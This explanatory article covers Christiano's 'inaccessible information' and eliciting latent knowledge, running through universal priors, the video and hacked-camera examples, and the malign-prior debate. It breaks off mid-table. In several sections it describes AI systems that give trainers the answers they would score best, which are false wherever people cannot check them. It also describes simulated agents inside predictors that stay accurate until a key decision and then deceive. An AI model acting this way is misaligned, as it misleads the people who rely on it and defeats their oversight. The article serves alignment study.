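# Inaccessible information: why the simplest predictors of human language may not answer hard-to-check questions truthfully

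## What a model may know that people cannot check

Inaccessible information is a term from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It means facts that a trained model may use in its predictions but that people can neither check nor reliably get the model to report. Paul Christiano introduced the term in a 2020 essay, and his first example is a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Developers can train and test this model by comparing its predictions with what Alice later says. A good model may well represent Alice's thoughts in detail, since they largely explain what she says. But nobody has a record of her thoughts to train on or test against, and the model has no output that describes them. Developers can access the representation only indirectly, for instance by asking what Alice would say under various conditions.

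Christiano and colleagues later called the task of getting such facts out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes it as designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI system which honestly reports its beliefs.

### Checking and transfer

Christiano calls a fact accessible if a person can check it directly or with the help of other accessible facts. By this definition, what Alice will do is accessible but what she is thinking is not. People can also check statistically, by varying conditions at random, what Alice would do in circumstances they can set up, but not in circumstances nobody can create. Accessibility is a matter of degree, but Christiano simplifies by asking only whether someone could check a fact even once during training.

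Facts can also become accessible by transfer, because the simplest model that supplies one piece of accessible information will probably supply other information too. Suppose developers train a model to predict the next minute, hour or day. If the simplest model that does this is a full physical simulation, it can also forecast next month or next year by running for longer. Those forecasts would then count as accessible even though nobody could check them during training. Christiano called this sort of transfer "kind of dicey" and said he did not know whether long-range predictions are accessible.

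The full definition combines the two mechanisms. Information is accessible if it belongs to the smallest set closed under both, meaning that applying either mechanism to members of the set never leads outside it. All other information is inaccessible. One can picture building the set in rounds, starting with what people observe directly, adding whatever they can check with the help of those observations, then adding whatever the simplest models of that material also report correctly, and repeating until nothing new is added. The set must be the smallest because the set of all facts is also closed, and using that set would make everything accessible. This requirement also excludes two claims, A and B, if people could check A only by already knowing B, and B only by already knowing A, because no round would add either.

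Christiano listed ten pairs of questions, each with one about an accessible fact and one about an inaccessible fact. One pair contrasts what a financial statement shows with how much money the account's owner really has. Anyone can check a prediction about the statement by reading it. But how much money the owner really has depends on who effectively controls the account and what would happen if the owner tried to spend the money. A statement can show a large balance in an account that somebody else can empty.

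Similarly, a computer's screen may not show whether an intruder has compromised the computer. An intruder who controls the machine also controls the display, so an infected computer's screen can look identical to a clean one's. A model that predicts the display over a long period might have to represent the intruder's software to get the rare discrepancies right, but it would still output only images of a screen.

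People can find out whether an argument convinces them by reading it, but this doesn't tell them whether it is correct, because people accept bad arguments and reject good ones. Of the ten pairs, this one is the most awkward for systems that answer questions, because a developer who rewards answers that people find convincing is measuring the accessible quantity while hoping for correctness.

### From a representation to a report

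Models build up inaccessible information because it helps them predict accessible information. Physicists do something similar when they infer that electrons exist from the behaviour of objects large enough to observe. Christiano worried less about scientific hypotheses, which are usually very simple, than about intuition. Someone who senses that Alice dislikes them, or that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, often has no better justification than a long record of such hunches turning out right. Machine learning does roughly the same thing, choosing whatever fits the record best without further justification.

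Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, imagines a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a neural network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because they are the most compact way to predict the planets far into the future. But the network does not output the laws, and nobody can read them off its millions or billions of weights. Turning its internal state into a sentence about masses and distances takes additional machinery that the prediction task did not require. Christiano called this missing part the "last mile". A model that predicts Alice's words may already do almost all the work of knowing what she thinks, but it would need additional machinery to describe her thoughts,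 which the simplest predictor lacks.

A commenter on Flint's post doubted that a network trained only on positions in the sky must contain Newton's laws. Astronomers in antiquity predicted those positions with models that had no theory of gravity, and the network might learn a similar model. The objection is fair, but whichever model the network learns, it still has no output that describes what it has learned.

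People who do not know the laws of gravity can also train the network to describe them, but they cannot compare its description with the truth. They can reward the description for being succinct and plausible, and a network could earn that reward either by translating what it represents into words (Christiano's "intended policy") or by producing whatever the training process would score best (his "instrumental policy").

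Flint read the essay as a broad argument against black-box search, in which developers define a large space of candidate policies, score their behaviour and keep the best scorer. A score on outputs cannot establish that the process behind them is honest, so he looked to understanding and design, the way engineers make aeroplanes and microwaves. Christiano agreed that the record of design in other fields is a reason for hope. But he answered that search was badly outperforming design in AI, and that "design" was basically another word for "find some way to do it", with no history of competitive designs to imitate.

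Friedl and colleagues represent this situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score that training maximises. A variable with an arrow into a decision is observable at that decision, meaning that the decision-maker has immediate access to it. Every other variable is latent. Their running example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports that include temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. Since sunshine affects the other measurements, the system may be able to infer it, but developers who have only the same reports cannot check an answer about sunshine against the truth. In the diagram, no arrow runs from sunshine to the training score.

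Whether a fact is latent depends on the observer and can change over time. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet remained latent until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from its calculated position. An AI system may likewise have instruments that its users lack, but it can also get more information than they do from the same data. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a person receives the same camera and LiDAR feeds as an autonomous drone (LiDAR measures distances with laser light). The person cannot interpret the LiDAR points, while the drone's software uses them to estimate the shape and distance of nearby objects. Better tools can make some latent variables observable, but Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that people will ever observe every fact they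 care about.

"Latent" and "inaccessible" overlap but don't mean the same thing. Sunshine is latent in the weather example, but Christiano's transfer mechanism would make it accessible if the simplest model of the reports also answered questions about sunshine correctly.

### Can anyone trust transfer?

Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, objected to this feature of the definition. The simplest model that fits the checkable facts might follow the instrumental policy, and its answers to uncheckable questions could then be false or misleading. He did not see why anyone should call those answers accessible.

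Christiano replied that he had meant correct transfer only. A model that transfers to saying that Neptune weighs 100 kilograms has not made Neptune's weight accessible. The weight is accessible if the model goes on to report it correctly, or at least if its answers carry real evidence about it. He then offered a restatement that he described as "more formal but less correct". Treat each question as a function *f* that takes a possible world and returns an answer. Choose an encoding *R* that turns questions into strings, write *w* for the real world, and find the simplest function *g* such that

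$$g(R(f)) = f(w) \quad \text{for every accessible } f.$$

A further question *f\** is accessible by transfer if, for some choice of encoding, there is a string *r\** for which

$$g(r^*) = f^*(w).$$

Suppose the checkable questions are about Mars's position on each of 300 nights, and the simplest *g* computes an orbit. Then the string for night 5,000 probably yields the true position, which makes that position accessible. But there may be no string that yields the reason Mars moves as it does. Taken literally, the condition is also too easy to meet, because if the answer to *f\** is yes or no, some string will make *g* return the right one by accident. This may be part of what Christiano meant by "less correct".

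Hubinger accepted the clarification but still argued that someone who receives an answer by transfer cannot tell whether it is correct. Without separate grounds for confidence, such as a strong guarantee of robustness, they have to treat all transferred answers as suspect, so correct transfer is also inaccessible "in some sense". He seems right. The definition still describes how facts and models relate, but people cannot use it to decide what to rely on. A forecast for next year could be accessible in Christiano's sense even if its readers have no good reason to act on it.

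### Simplicity and the universal prior

The theory behind the word *simplest* in Christiano's definition of the simplest model comes from the study of priors. A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence arrives. Someone who draws a coin from a bag with 99 fair coins and one two-headed coin should start with a 1 per cent prior that the coin is two-headed. If the coin then lands heads seven times in a row, the odds that it is two-headed are multiplied by 128, which makes this slightly more likely than not.

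The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to write it down as a program. A short program can print "01" half a million times, but a program that prints a million digits from random coin flips almost certainly has to contain nearly all of them. A simplicity prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit, so a program ten bits longer than a rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

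Some preference for shorter programs is hard to avoid. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so at most a thousand programs can have a probability of one in a thousand or higher. Since there are infinitely many programs, any prior that covers them all must give sufficiently long ones a very low probability. Over any finite range of lengths, a prior could still favour longer programs. Halving the probability for each extra bit is a convention that the counting argument does not require.

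A universal prior is one that gives every computable prior's predictions at least a fixed fraction of the weight that prior gives them. The standard one goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964, and Marcus Hutter states it in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The sum covers the programs *p* whose output begins with the data *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is a program's length in bits. Put another way, *M*(*x*) is the chance that the computer prints something beginning with *x* when flips of a fair coin write its program. Hutter's theorem gives the fixed fraction:

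$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x),$$

where ρ is any prior in a broad class that includes all the computable ones and *K*(ρ) is the length of its shortest description. If ρ takes 20 bits to describe and gives some data a probability of one half, *M* gives the same data at least one chance in about two million. That sounds negligible, but the factor of 2⁻²⁰ does not shrink further as more data comes in. If ρ keeps predicting well, *M* can fall behind it by only a bounded amount.

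Nobody can compute *M* exactly, because some programs run on without printing anything and there is no general way to tell whether they ever will. Its values also depend on the choice of universal computer. *M* is an idealisation of learning in which the shortest program that fits the data has the greatest weight. In that idealisation, a model needs extra code to translate its representation into a report, and each bit of that code halves the model's weight.

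### Truthful and honest answers

When people ask for good answers to questions they cannot check, they may want truthfulness or honesty. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call an AI system truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. A system that mistakes a plane in the sky for a bird is honest but not truthful if it answers "a bird", and dishonest if it answers "a plane", even though that statement is true.

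Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard because people can assess it without settling what it means for an AI system to believe something, or whether such systems have beliefs at all. They also see a loophole in honesty. If false statements bring rewards, an honest system has an incentive to believe them, a failure they call "strategic delusion". Truthfulness is also more demanding, and they argue that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest.

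Testing whether a statement is truthful means comparing it with the world, which by definition people cannot do when the information is inaccessible. A test of honesty instead compares the statement with what the system believes, so it requires a way to find out those beliefs other than by asking the system. Since the first test is unavailable, work on the problem mostly aims at honesty, even though people ultimately want truth. If a system has an accurate picture of the world and reports it honestly, its answers will be true even where nobody can check them.

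### Why the gap was thought dangerous

Christiano connected inaccessible information to competition between AI systems. For any plan by which a system might gain influence, there may be an equally effective plan that leaves people well off in the long run, but it does not help people who cannot recognise it. They would be at a disadvantage if "this plan leads to human flourishing" were inaccessible while "that plan leads to a lot of paperclips", the usual stand-in for an arbitrary goal, were accessible. He argued that this becomes a safety problem when people care about inaccessible facts, agents that use those facts outcompete agents that do not, and some AI systems can use them to acquire influence.

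People care about such facts, which is the easiest part of the argument to accept. They want those around them to be happy, not just to smile on camera, and they want to reach correct moral conclusions rather than merely believe they have. Christiano doubted that one could instead pick a checkable quantity that captures everything worth having and aim for that, partly because when much happens out of sight, something is likely to be manipulating the visible indicators.

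He illustrated the competitive advantage with a company run entirely by A/B tests, which try two versions of something on different customers and keep the one that scores better on an easily checked metric. The company would use up every resource it could not measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, its customers would lose their goodwill toward it, its research would stall, and it would end up unable to hire and in trouble with regulators. People who judged an AI system's plans only by checkable results would risk the same losses. They could gain something visible by leaking critical information, alienating an ally or going into debt, and rivals could tempt them into bad trades by hiding the downsides.

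A commenter proposed counting the missing resources by measuring how well a person could pursue a wide range of goals on average, whatever their actual goals are. Damage to goodwill or to a codebase would lower this measure. The commenter conceded that the measure is itself inaccessible, though less so than a person's true values, and Christiano replied that access to it would be progress but wouldn't cover everything. The comparison with the company shows that easily checked metrics are a poor guide on their own. People with AI advisers might have a better guide, but only if the advisers can be made to report what they represent.

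The remaining condition is that some AI systems can plan with inaccessible facts. Christiano thought this would hold if at least one long-term goal that rewards accumulating influence were accessible. "Total reward over the next 50 years" might be, as a natural extension of "total reward over the next 50 minutes". People need access to one particular quantity, human flourishing, but a dangerous system could use almost any other. He left aside whether anyone would build such a system and how much harm it would do.

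Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, thought the idea important but "deceptively hard to reason about". His own approach to alignment often relied on approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. This assumes that human reasoning still works well when it continues for longer than anyone has observed. He thought it reasonably likely that AI systems would inherit this property, in which case the main risk would be the more familiar one of systems that reason well but pursue the wrong goals.

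The methods Christiano favoured also faced this difficulty. In iterated amplification, a person works through hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and developers train the next assistant to match the result. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Christiano doubted that either method could scale indefinitely on its own, because at some point a model would have knowledge that the method never brings out. When asked for an example, he gave how well an action would position someone to flourish. This depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is and whether somebody is manipulating the person, and a model may judge these things using internal features that only trial and error has validated.

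Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the essay, agreed about the difficulty and was more pessimistic about overcoming it. Debate relies on what would convince a judge, and amplification on what a person would conclude after thinking for a given time. Both are accessible proxies for what people want to know. Even if the proxies remain reliable under pressure, relying on them reduces performance, since a system that pursues paperclips can apply everything it knows directly. Christiano seemed to her to believe that a method for unlocking inaccessible information would close this gap. She thought it likely that there is an inherent tradeoff between safety and performance, so any such method would either open a new line of attack or reduce performance in a new way.

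Kosoy did not prove the trade-off, and Christiano called his own argument informal and saw a reasonable chance that one of its gaps would allow a solution. Christiano wanted a solution to produce honest systems that perform as well as their rivals, while Kosoy hoped for one that gives a long enough period in which aligned superhuman systems are in use and no unaligned transformative system is. She would use that period to set up a defence.

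## Why the simplest predictor may answer by modelling people

Hutter's theorem shows that a universal prior eventually predicts about as well as any computable prior. It doesn't show how the programs with the most weight arrive at their predictions, which is where Christiano's argument about human answers starts. In direct specification, a short program describes the world as people believe it to be, and the universal prior weights that program according to its length. But a universal prior also contains programs that act as priors themselves, or that simulate somebody who has a prior, and one of these may make the same predictions in fewer bits. Christiano calls this indirect specification.

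### A better language inside a worse one

Christiano's example is a wasteful programming language in which every character has to appear ten times in a row before it does anything. The language is still universal, because a programmer can write any program in it at ten times the usual length.

Suppose every program takes ten times as many characters in the wasteful language as in an ordinary one, so a 1,000-character program takes 10,000. The programmer could instead start with an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in another language, and write the rest in the ordinary language. If the interpreter is normally 100 characters long, it takes 1,000 in the wasteful language, and the total is 2,000. In general, a program of ordinary length *L* takes 10*L* characters directly and 1,000 + *L* through the interpreter, so using the interpreter is shorter for any program longer than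 111 characters. If each character counts as one bit, the interpreter version of the 1,000-character program gets 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the direct version.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, describes a version of this language based on Python. It deletes any letter or digit that does not appear ten times in a row, except inside quoted text, and then runs what is left as ordinary Python. Python has a command called *exec* that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to write *exec* with each letter repeated ten times and put normal Python in the quotation marks. Xu points out that if the wasteful language had a security feature that Python lacks, its shortest programs would not have it, because they would all run through *exec*. A developer who chooses a prior for its good properties has a similar problem if training finds a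 program that contains a different prior.

The theory of universal priors does not exclude such detours and even relies on them. To prove that one universal machine gives every program at least a fixed fraction of its weight on another machine, mathematicians put an interpreter in front of the program and count the interpreter's length. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the result for any two universal machines *U* and *V*. The ratio between the probabilities that their priors assign to the same data *x* always stays between two positive constants:

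$$a \le \frac{M_V(x)}{M_U(x)} \le b.$$ Since the constants do not grow with the data, specialists usually treat the choice of machine as unimportant and prove only results that hold for every machine.

With limited data, however, the choice can matter a lot. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the error bounds are finite but arbitrarily large on any particular sequence, and cites work by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter in which any policy in any environment can be optimal on some universal machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes to remedy this by having everyone agree on a single minimal machine. People could still write in their preferred languages by supplying interpreters, but the error bounds would then include the length of those interpreters and of a pointer, a short address that picks out one item from a larger collection.

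Real programming languages are much less wasteful than the one in the example. Christiano still expects indirect specification to be shorter, because drawing a program at random is a poor way to form expectations even in a good language. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its own world could reach a better prior by reasoning. It could ignore every program that doesn't explain why the agent exists, and every program in which its actions make no difference. This would eliminate almost all programs and leave much more weight for the rest. If describing such an agent takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the shortest way to specify the data is through the agent. Christiano finds this convincing for realistic data, but it is a conjecture, since nobody has measured the lengths involved. He also says that there is no sharp line between direct and indirect specification.

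### Questions in ordinary language

The same thing can happen when developers train a model to answer informal questions. Suppose they record several days of video and want to ask questions about what happens next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" They have people answer such questions about the period just after the recording, then train the model to produce those answers from the video and the question.

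A model that does this well needs a detailed world-model. It has to represent Alice, her habits, the trains, and the people who write the answers, since they are part of the same world. The intended policy adds a translation between the world-model and English, which is long because English has no short definition. The world-model might represent a body moving along a railway line, but the translation still has to specify that Alice "takes" a train if she rides it and not if she only walks through a carriage, and whether "home" includes the friend's flat where she has been staying. Conventions like these are largely independent of one another, so a program cannot compress them much. Christiano wasn't sure whether there is a shorter way to write the translation.

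The instrumental policy needs no separate translation, because the people in the world-model already speak English. It only needs a pointer to the place in the world-model that represents what somebody will enter as the answer. In Christiano's analysis, the intended policy specifies both people and language, even though one could infer the language from a good enough description of the people. The instrumental policy avoids the extra bits used to specify the language separately.

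The two policies give the same answers as long as the people labelling the data know what is going on. But suppose the world-model correctly predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow, in a way the labellers would never discover. When asked whether anyone will blackmail her, the intended policy answers yes and the instrumental policy answers no.

One commenter doubted that the distinction was clear, since people set up the whole process and any "real" answer is ultimately a human one. A guard who says that nobody entered the data centre may know that an authorised colleague did, and mean only that there was no intruder. Christiano agreed that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but he described a case without this ambiguity. An intruder enters the data centre, takes control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs and removes every trace of the visit.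 "Nobody entered" is then plainly wrong, although anybody who relied on the logs would say it.

Another commenter mentioned questions such as "Is this good art?", where the right answer partly depends on who is answering. Answering such a question well requires modelling the respondent. The difficulty arises with questions whose answers do not depend on what the respondent believes.

### M, M* and BAD

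Christiano also made a more general form of the argument that covers any training method that scores answers. Let M be a model (here, not the universal prior) that outputs only accessible facts, such as what Alice will say next. Let M\* be a model that uses all of M's machinery and also outputs what M represents about inaccessible facts, such as whether Alice is happy. By the definition of inaccessible information, M\* is at least somewhat more complex than M.

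At first this seems easy to fix by rewarding answers that are correct where developers can check them, and plausible and consistent where they cannot. M would do badly under this rule because it alone does not produce coherent answers about Alice's happiness, while M\* would do well. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the loss that the developers assign to answer *y* on question *x*, where lower is better.

The flaw is that the loss is itself accessible, since the developers calculate it during training, so M can predict it. This makes possible a third model, which Christiano calls BAD. BAD uses M to predict how the developers would score each possible answer to a question, then gives the answer with the lowest predicted loss. When asked whether Alice is happy, it in effect gives the answer that would most please the person training it. Describing this procedure may take far fewer bits than describing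 the additional machinery in M\*.

BAD also fits the training data at least as well as M\*, provided that M predicts the loss accurately. If the predictions are exact, BAD picks the answer with the lowest loss on every question, so that

$$L(x, \mathrm{BAD}(x)) \le L(x, M^*(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

BAD outputs the answer that it predicts will have the lowest loss, so if its predictions are exact, its loss is never higher than that of M\*. If no prediction is wrong by more than ε, its loss is at most 2ε higher. Suppose a trainer has only ever seen Alice smiling and marks down answers that seem hard to believe. If Alice is in fact miserable, M\* outputs the true answer and loses points, while BAD outputs that she is happy and gets full marks.

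Tests on checkable questions do not expose BAD, because when the trainer knows the answer, the true answer gets the best score and BAD gives it. If the developers design their scoring so that no answer ever scores higher than the true one, M\* and BAD score equally well, and which one they get depends on the prior.

The assumption about accurate predictions matters because a weak M may model the loss too poorly for BAD to do well, and M\* could then outperform it. Consistency checks between answers and a very large number of possible answers also make BAD's task harder. Christiano noted that people aren't very good at lying. He expected these obstacles to shrink as models improve, and thought BAD would already match M\* by the time both were at human level.

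When developers train a model to reproduce people's recorded answers, the best-scoring answer is the one a person would give. BAD then amounts to predicting people, which is the most common form of the instrumental policy.

### How many bits the shortcut saves

In Christiano's illustrative numbers for the video example, the world-model takes *N* bits to describe, where *N* is a trillion. The intended policy takes *N* + 10,000 bits, because translating the world-model into language takes another 10,000. The instrumental policy takes *N* + 1,000 bits, because pointing to what people would say takes another 1,000.

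The difference of 9,000 bits is only nine billionths of the total, which makes it look negligible. But each of those bits halves the weight, and the *N* bits that both programs share cancel out:

$$\frac{2^{-(N+1{,}000)}}{2^{-(N+10{,}000)}} = 2^{9{,}000} \approx 10^{2{,}709}.$$

The prior odds thus favour the instrumental policy by a 2,710-digit number to one. Training data can change these odds only through questions that the two policies answer differently, so even a billion questions about events that the labellers saw clearly would leave the odds unchanged.

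Christiano chose the numbers to show how the calculation works, and nobody has measured how many bits the translation or the pointer would take in a real system. The conclusion depends mainly on which of them takes more. A gap of 20 bits would still favour the instrumental policy by about a million to one, but the result would reverse if the translation took fewer bits than the pointer.

### When the labels are wrong

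Human mistakes give the instrumental policy a separate advantage, even if both policies have the same description length. Suppose somebody counting the chairs in a room overlooks one hidden behind a table. People who later study a video of the room miss it too, so the wrong number stays in the training data. If a model can infer from other evidence that there are five chairs, and can also predict that people will count four, training penalises the intended policy for answering five and rewards the instrumental policy for answering four.

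Some more invented numbers can be used to estimate how quickly this matters. Suppose each policy assigns 99 per cent probability to the label it predicts and 1 per cent to the alternative. The policies do equally well on every correct label. On a wrong label that the instrumental policy predicts, the intended policy assigns the recorded answer 1 per cent instead of 99, and so loses about 6.6 bits relative to the instrumental policy. Even if the intended policy started 9,000 bits ahead, about 1,360 such labels would cancel its lead. If one label in a hundred is wrong in this way, that takes roughly 136,000 labels. More data of the same kind then favours the instrumental policy further, because the intended policy's advantage from the prior is fixed while its total loss on wrong labels keeps growing.

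Only mistakes that the model can predict have this effect. If nothing in its world-model represents the hidden chair, both policies answer four. If a tired labeller presses the wrong key at random, neither policy can predict the slip, so the instrumental policy gains little from it. The harmful errors are those that people make systematically and that a capable model can predict better than they can. Deception and manipulation produce errors of this kind, and people would most want an honest answer in those situations.

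### What the theory proves

Mathematicians have proved that universal priors agree up to constant factors, and that a universal prior gives data a probability of at least 2⁻ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. It follows from the definitions that BAD scores at least as well as M\* if BAD predicts the scores exactly, and that a policy that matches systematic mistakes will overtake one that does not if the mistakes continue.

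No theorem shows that a pointer to human answers is shorter than a translation of the world-model, and the constants in the theory allow either result. On a universal machine with the whole translation built in as a single command, the intended policy would need very few extra bits and would probably be the shorter one. Such a machine would be an odd choice, since somebody would have to build English into it, but the example shows that the 9,000-bit gap depends on the machine as well as on the two policies. The count also holds only if the model represents the things people ask about in a form both policies can use, which may fail if it describes the world very differently from people.

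The step from universal priors to neural networks is also a conjecture. Developers adjust the weights of a fixed-size network until it fits the data, rather than searching through programs in order of length. The argument applies only if this procedure also prefers solutions with short descriptions. Sterkenburg (2026) observes that researchers now regularly cite Solomonoff induction (prediction with the universal prior) as a possible part of the explanation of deep learning. Their interest is a reason to take the analogy seriously, but it does not show that the analogy holds. Some researchers argue that counting bits in this way gives the wrong answer for trained networks.

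In 2020 Christiano considered these problems huge obstructions in theory but was unsure how serious they were in practice. He later wrote that he did not know whether the tendency to predict human answers was a core difficulty of alignment or a relatively unimportant special case. He worked on it partly because he wanted a method that would be safe whatever future AI systems are like.

### Agents among the hypotheses

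A program that predicts human answers can do harm without having any goals. It gives bad answers wherever people are mistaken, and people who rely on those answers make bad decisions. Christiano was also concerned about programs that contain agents with their own goals. An agent with almost any long-term goal may have reason to predict well for a while, because a program that predicts badly loses its influence. If one of those goals takes very few bits to specify, the simplest good predictor might contain an agent that pursues it. The agent could start giving false predictions once nobody can check them, or once a single false prediction would advance its goal enough.

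Christiano first argued for this in 2016 in the setting of Solomonoff induction. Xu's version uses the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings, while others simulate the whole Earth or the whole universe from its beginning and then read off the typing. The universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so it may penalise simulating the universe less than simulating the Earth, whose starting conditions take more bits to describe. Picking out one person's typing from the simulated universe still takes many bits. Another program simulates a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and output a record of what the person types.

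Xu thinks such a universe might take very little information to specify. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. He guesses that the rule, a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and a way of reading the output would together take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. He estimates that a predictor would have a million bytes or more of information before an important decision.

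The inhabitants might notice that their physics is simple and infer that somebody's predictor includes their universe. They could then try to control whichever part of their universe the predictor reads, match the real data for as long as necessary, and change the output when an important decision depends on it. A program that predicts correctly and then turns harmful in this way need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the inhabitants decide on the change themselves and it takes no extra bits to specify.

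The inhabitants would also have an advantage over the direct hypothesis, because they can concentrate on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the inhabitants' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the inhabitants could increase the weight they give to each relevant case by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (Jessica Taylor, 2017) explains that Solomonoff induction cannot make this adjustment on its own. Taylor thought a modified form of induction might, but that aliens could then fill real planets with copies of human civilisation, and the predictor would have trouble determining which copy it was in.

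The main published rebuttal is Michael Cohen's *Response to "What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?"* (2021). Cohen represents the program as a machine that calculates on work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. The inhabitants live on the work tapes, and nothing on the output tape ever affects them, so they cannot discover which events in their world produce which output. For every machine that writes 1 in a given situation, there is an equally likely machine that writes 0. In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each. However intelligent the inhabitants are, they would have to guess among 3⁸⁰ combinations, which takes about 127 bits.

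Cohen adds that if the inhabitants believe somebody is simulating them to make predictions, they can infer that their world's output has matched the data so far. They then have a reason to change nothing, since a wrong prediction would end the simulation.

Christiano accepted Cohen's limit on guessing but not the conclusion. He argued that the direct hypothesis also needs a rule that reads the data from a particular camera or hard drive in a simulated universe, and hardly any rules do that. The camera's builders knew nothing about the machine, whereas the inhabitants could work out which kinds of events a simple rule would be likely to read, such as the most energetic ones, and control many of them at once. Christiano conceded that a camera on Earth exists earlier in history and has fewer interesting structures competing with it, but he thought these effects were small. His reply shows that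 Cohen's limit does not rule out the inhabitants succeeding, because they only need to do better than the camera. But nobody has calculated the probability for either, so the reply does not show that they would succeed.

A different objection, from the blogger nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024), is that the inhabitants would have very little influence over any prior people actually use. They would have influence over the universal prior, but no program can compute it, so nobody uses it and the inhabitants could never simulate anyone who did. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates an entire universe is extremely slow. A commenter answered that the inhabitants could influence a process without simulating it in full. An expert who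 advises a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government.

Error bounds give only limited protection. In the discussion of Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one commenter relied on a theorem that limits the total error of this kind of predictor, compared with any efficient program in its range. The commenter also thought that a predictor running inside another program would almost never be the shortest way to produce the data. Another commenter replied that the theorem limits only the total, so an agent could stay within it and save its errors for the moments that matter. If the limit were 1,000 bits, for example, the agent could give the true outcome a probability of about one in a thousand on 100 occasions.

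Wyeth long rejected the argument but came to think it was not obviously flawed. He still listed many conditions the other universe would have to meet. It must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and its inhabitants must have enormous computing resources and care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit. He guessed that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice". The argument about human answers needs none of those conditions, because the only agents it requires are the people whose answers the model has learned to predict.

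## What happens when the AI and people describe the world differently

The instrumental policy was simple in the video example because the world-model already represented the people who labelled the answers. Christiano later described a second way the same failure can happen, even if the world-model doesn't represent people. A model of a garden, for example, might have no reason to represent them, but that wouldn't guarantee honest answers.

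A model that answers questions in ordinary language needs human concepts, whatever the subject. For example, it may represent a garden as millions of moving parts, with no variable for a tree, and someone may still ask how many trees there are. To answer, the model has to connect these parts to the human idea of a tree. Christiano worries that the shortest way to do this may be to generate a picture of the garden and work out what a person would conclude from it, which gives a wrong answer whenever the picture is misleading.

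### Two world-models and a map between them

Christiano writes a person's world-model as *W* = (*S*, *P*, Ω, *O*). *S* is the set of histories the person can conceive of, where a history is a whole sequence of events, such as several solid objects moving over time. *P* gives each history a probability, combining the person's expectations about how things start (cars are probably on the road and fish in the sea) and how they change. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and *O* gives the observation each history would produce.

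People also know what their words mean in terms of their own world-model. Christiano represents this with a function called Answer, which takes a question and a probability distribution over *S* and returns an answer in ordinary language. A person who observes ω works out which histories could have produced it and answers accordingly:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big).$$

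Real people make mistakes and run out of time, so this formula describes an idealised person. Christiano did not think human thought works this way, but he expected the difficulty to appear in more realistic cases too.

The AI has its own world-model, *W*′ = (*S*′, *P*′, Ω, *O*′). It shares the set of observations with people, because both watch the same videos, but its histories may consist of quite different things. The intended policy therefore needs a map *c* from *S*′ to *S*, which might group small parts into objects or sort plants into the kinds that people recognise. The AI draws conclusions in its own world-model, translates them with *c* and then applies Answer:

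$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega))\big).$$

Both formulas start from the same recording, but the AI may learn more from it. If a faint flicker shows that somebody is replaying an old file, *P*′ may account for the replay while *P* treats the flicker as noise.

HumanAnswer also connects the two world-models, though only through observations. One can take any history *s*′ in the AI's world-model, generate the video it would produce, and ask what a person would infer from that video. Christiano calls this indirect map *c*\*:

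$$c^*(s')=P\big(s\mid O(s)=O'(s')\big).$$

It returns a probability distribution because several human histories can produce the same video. A program that already contains both world-models can compute *c*\* with a few more instructions, but it has to store *c* separately.

### The hacked camera

Some invented numbers show how the two maps differ. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a room contains a cat and its camera works, and a 0.1 per cent chance that the room is empty and somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat. The remaining 49.9 per cent is for an empty room with a working camera. If the real cat and the hack would produce exactly the same video, a person who sees a cat on the screen should conclude that

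$$P(\text{real cat}\mid\text{video of a cat})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.001}\approx 0.998.$$

Suppose also that the AI's world-model represents correctly what is in the room and what has happened to the camera.

| In the AI's world-model | On the video | Answer through *c* | Answer through *c*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, working camera | Cat | Cat | Cat (99.8% sure) |
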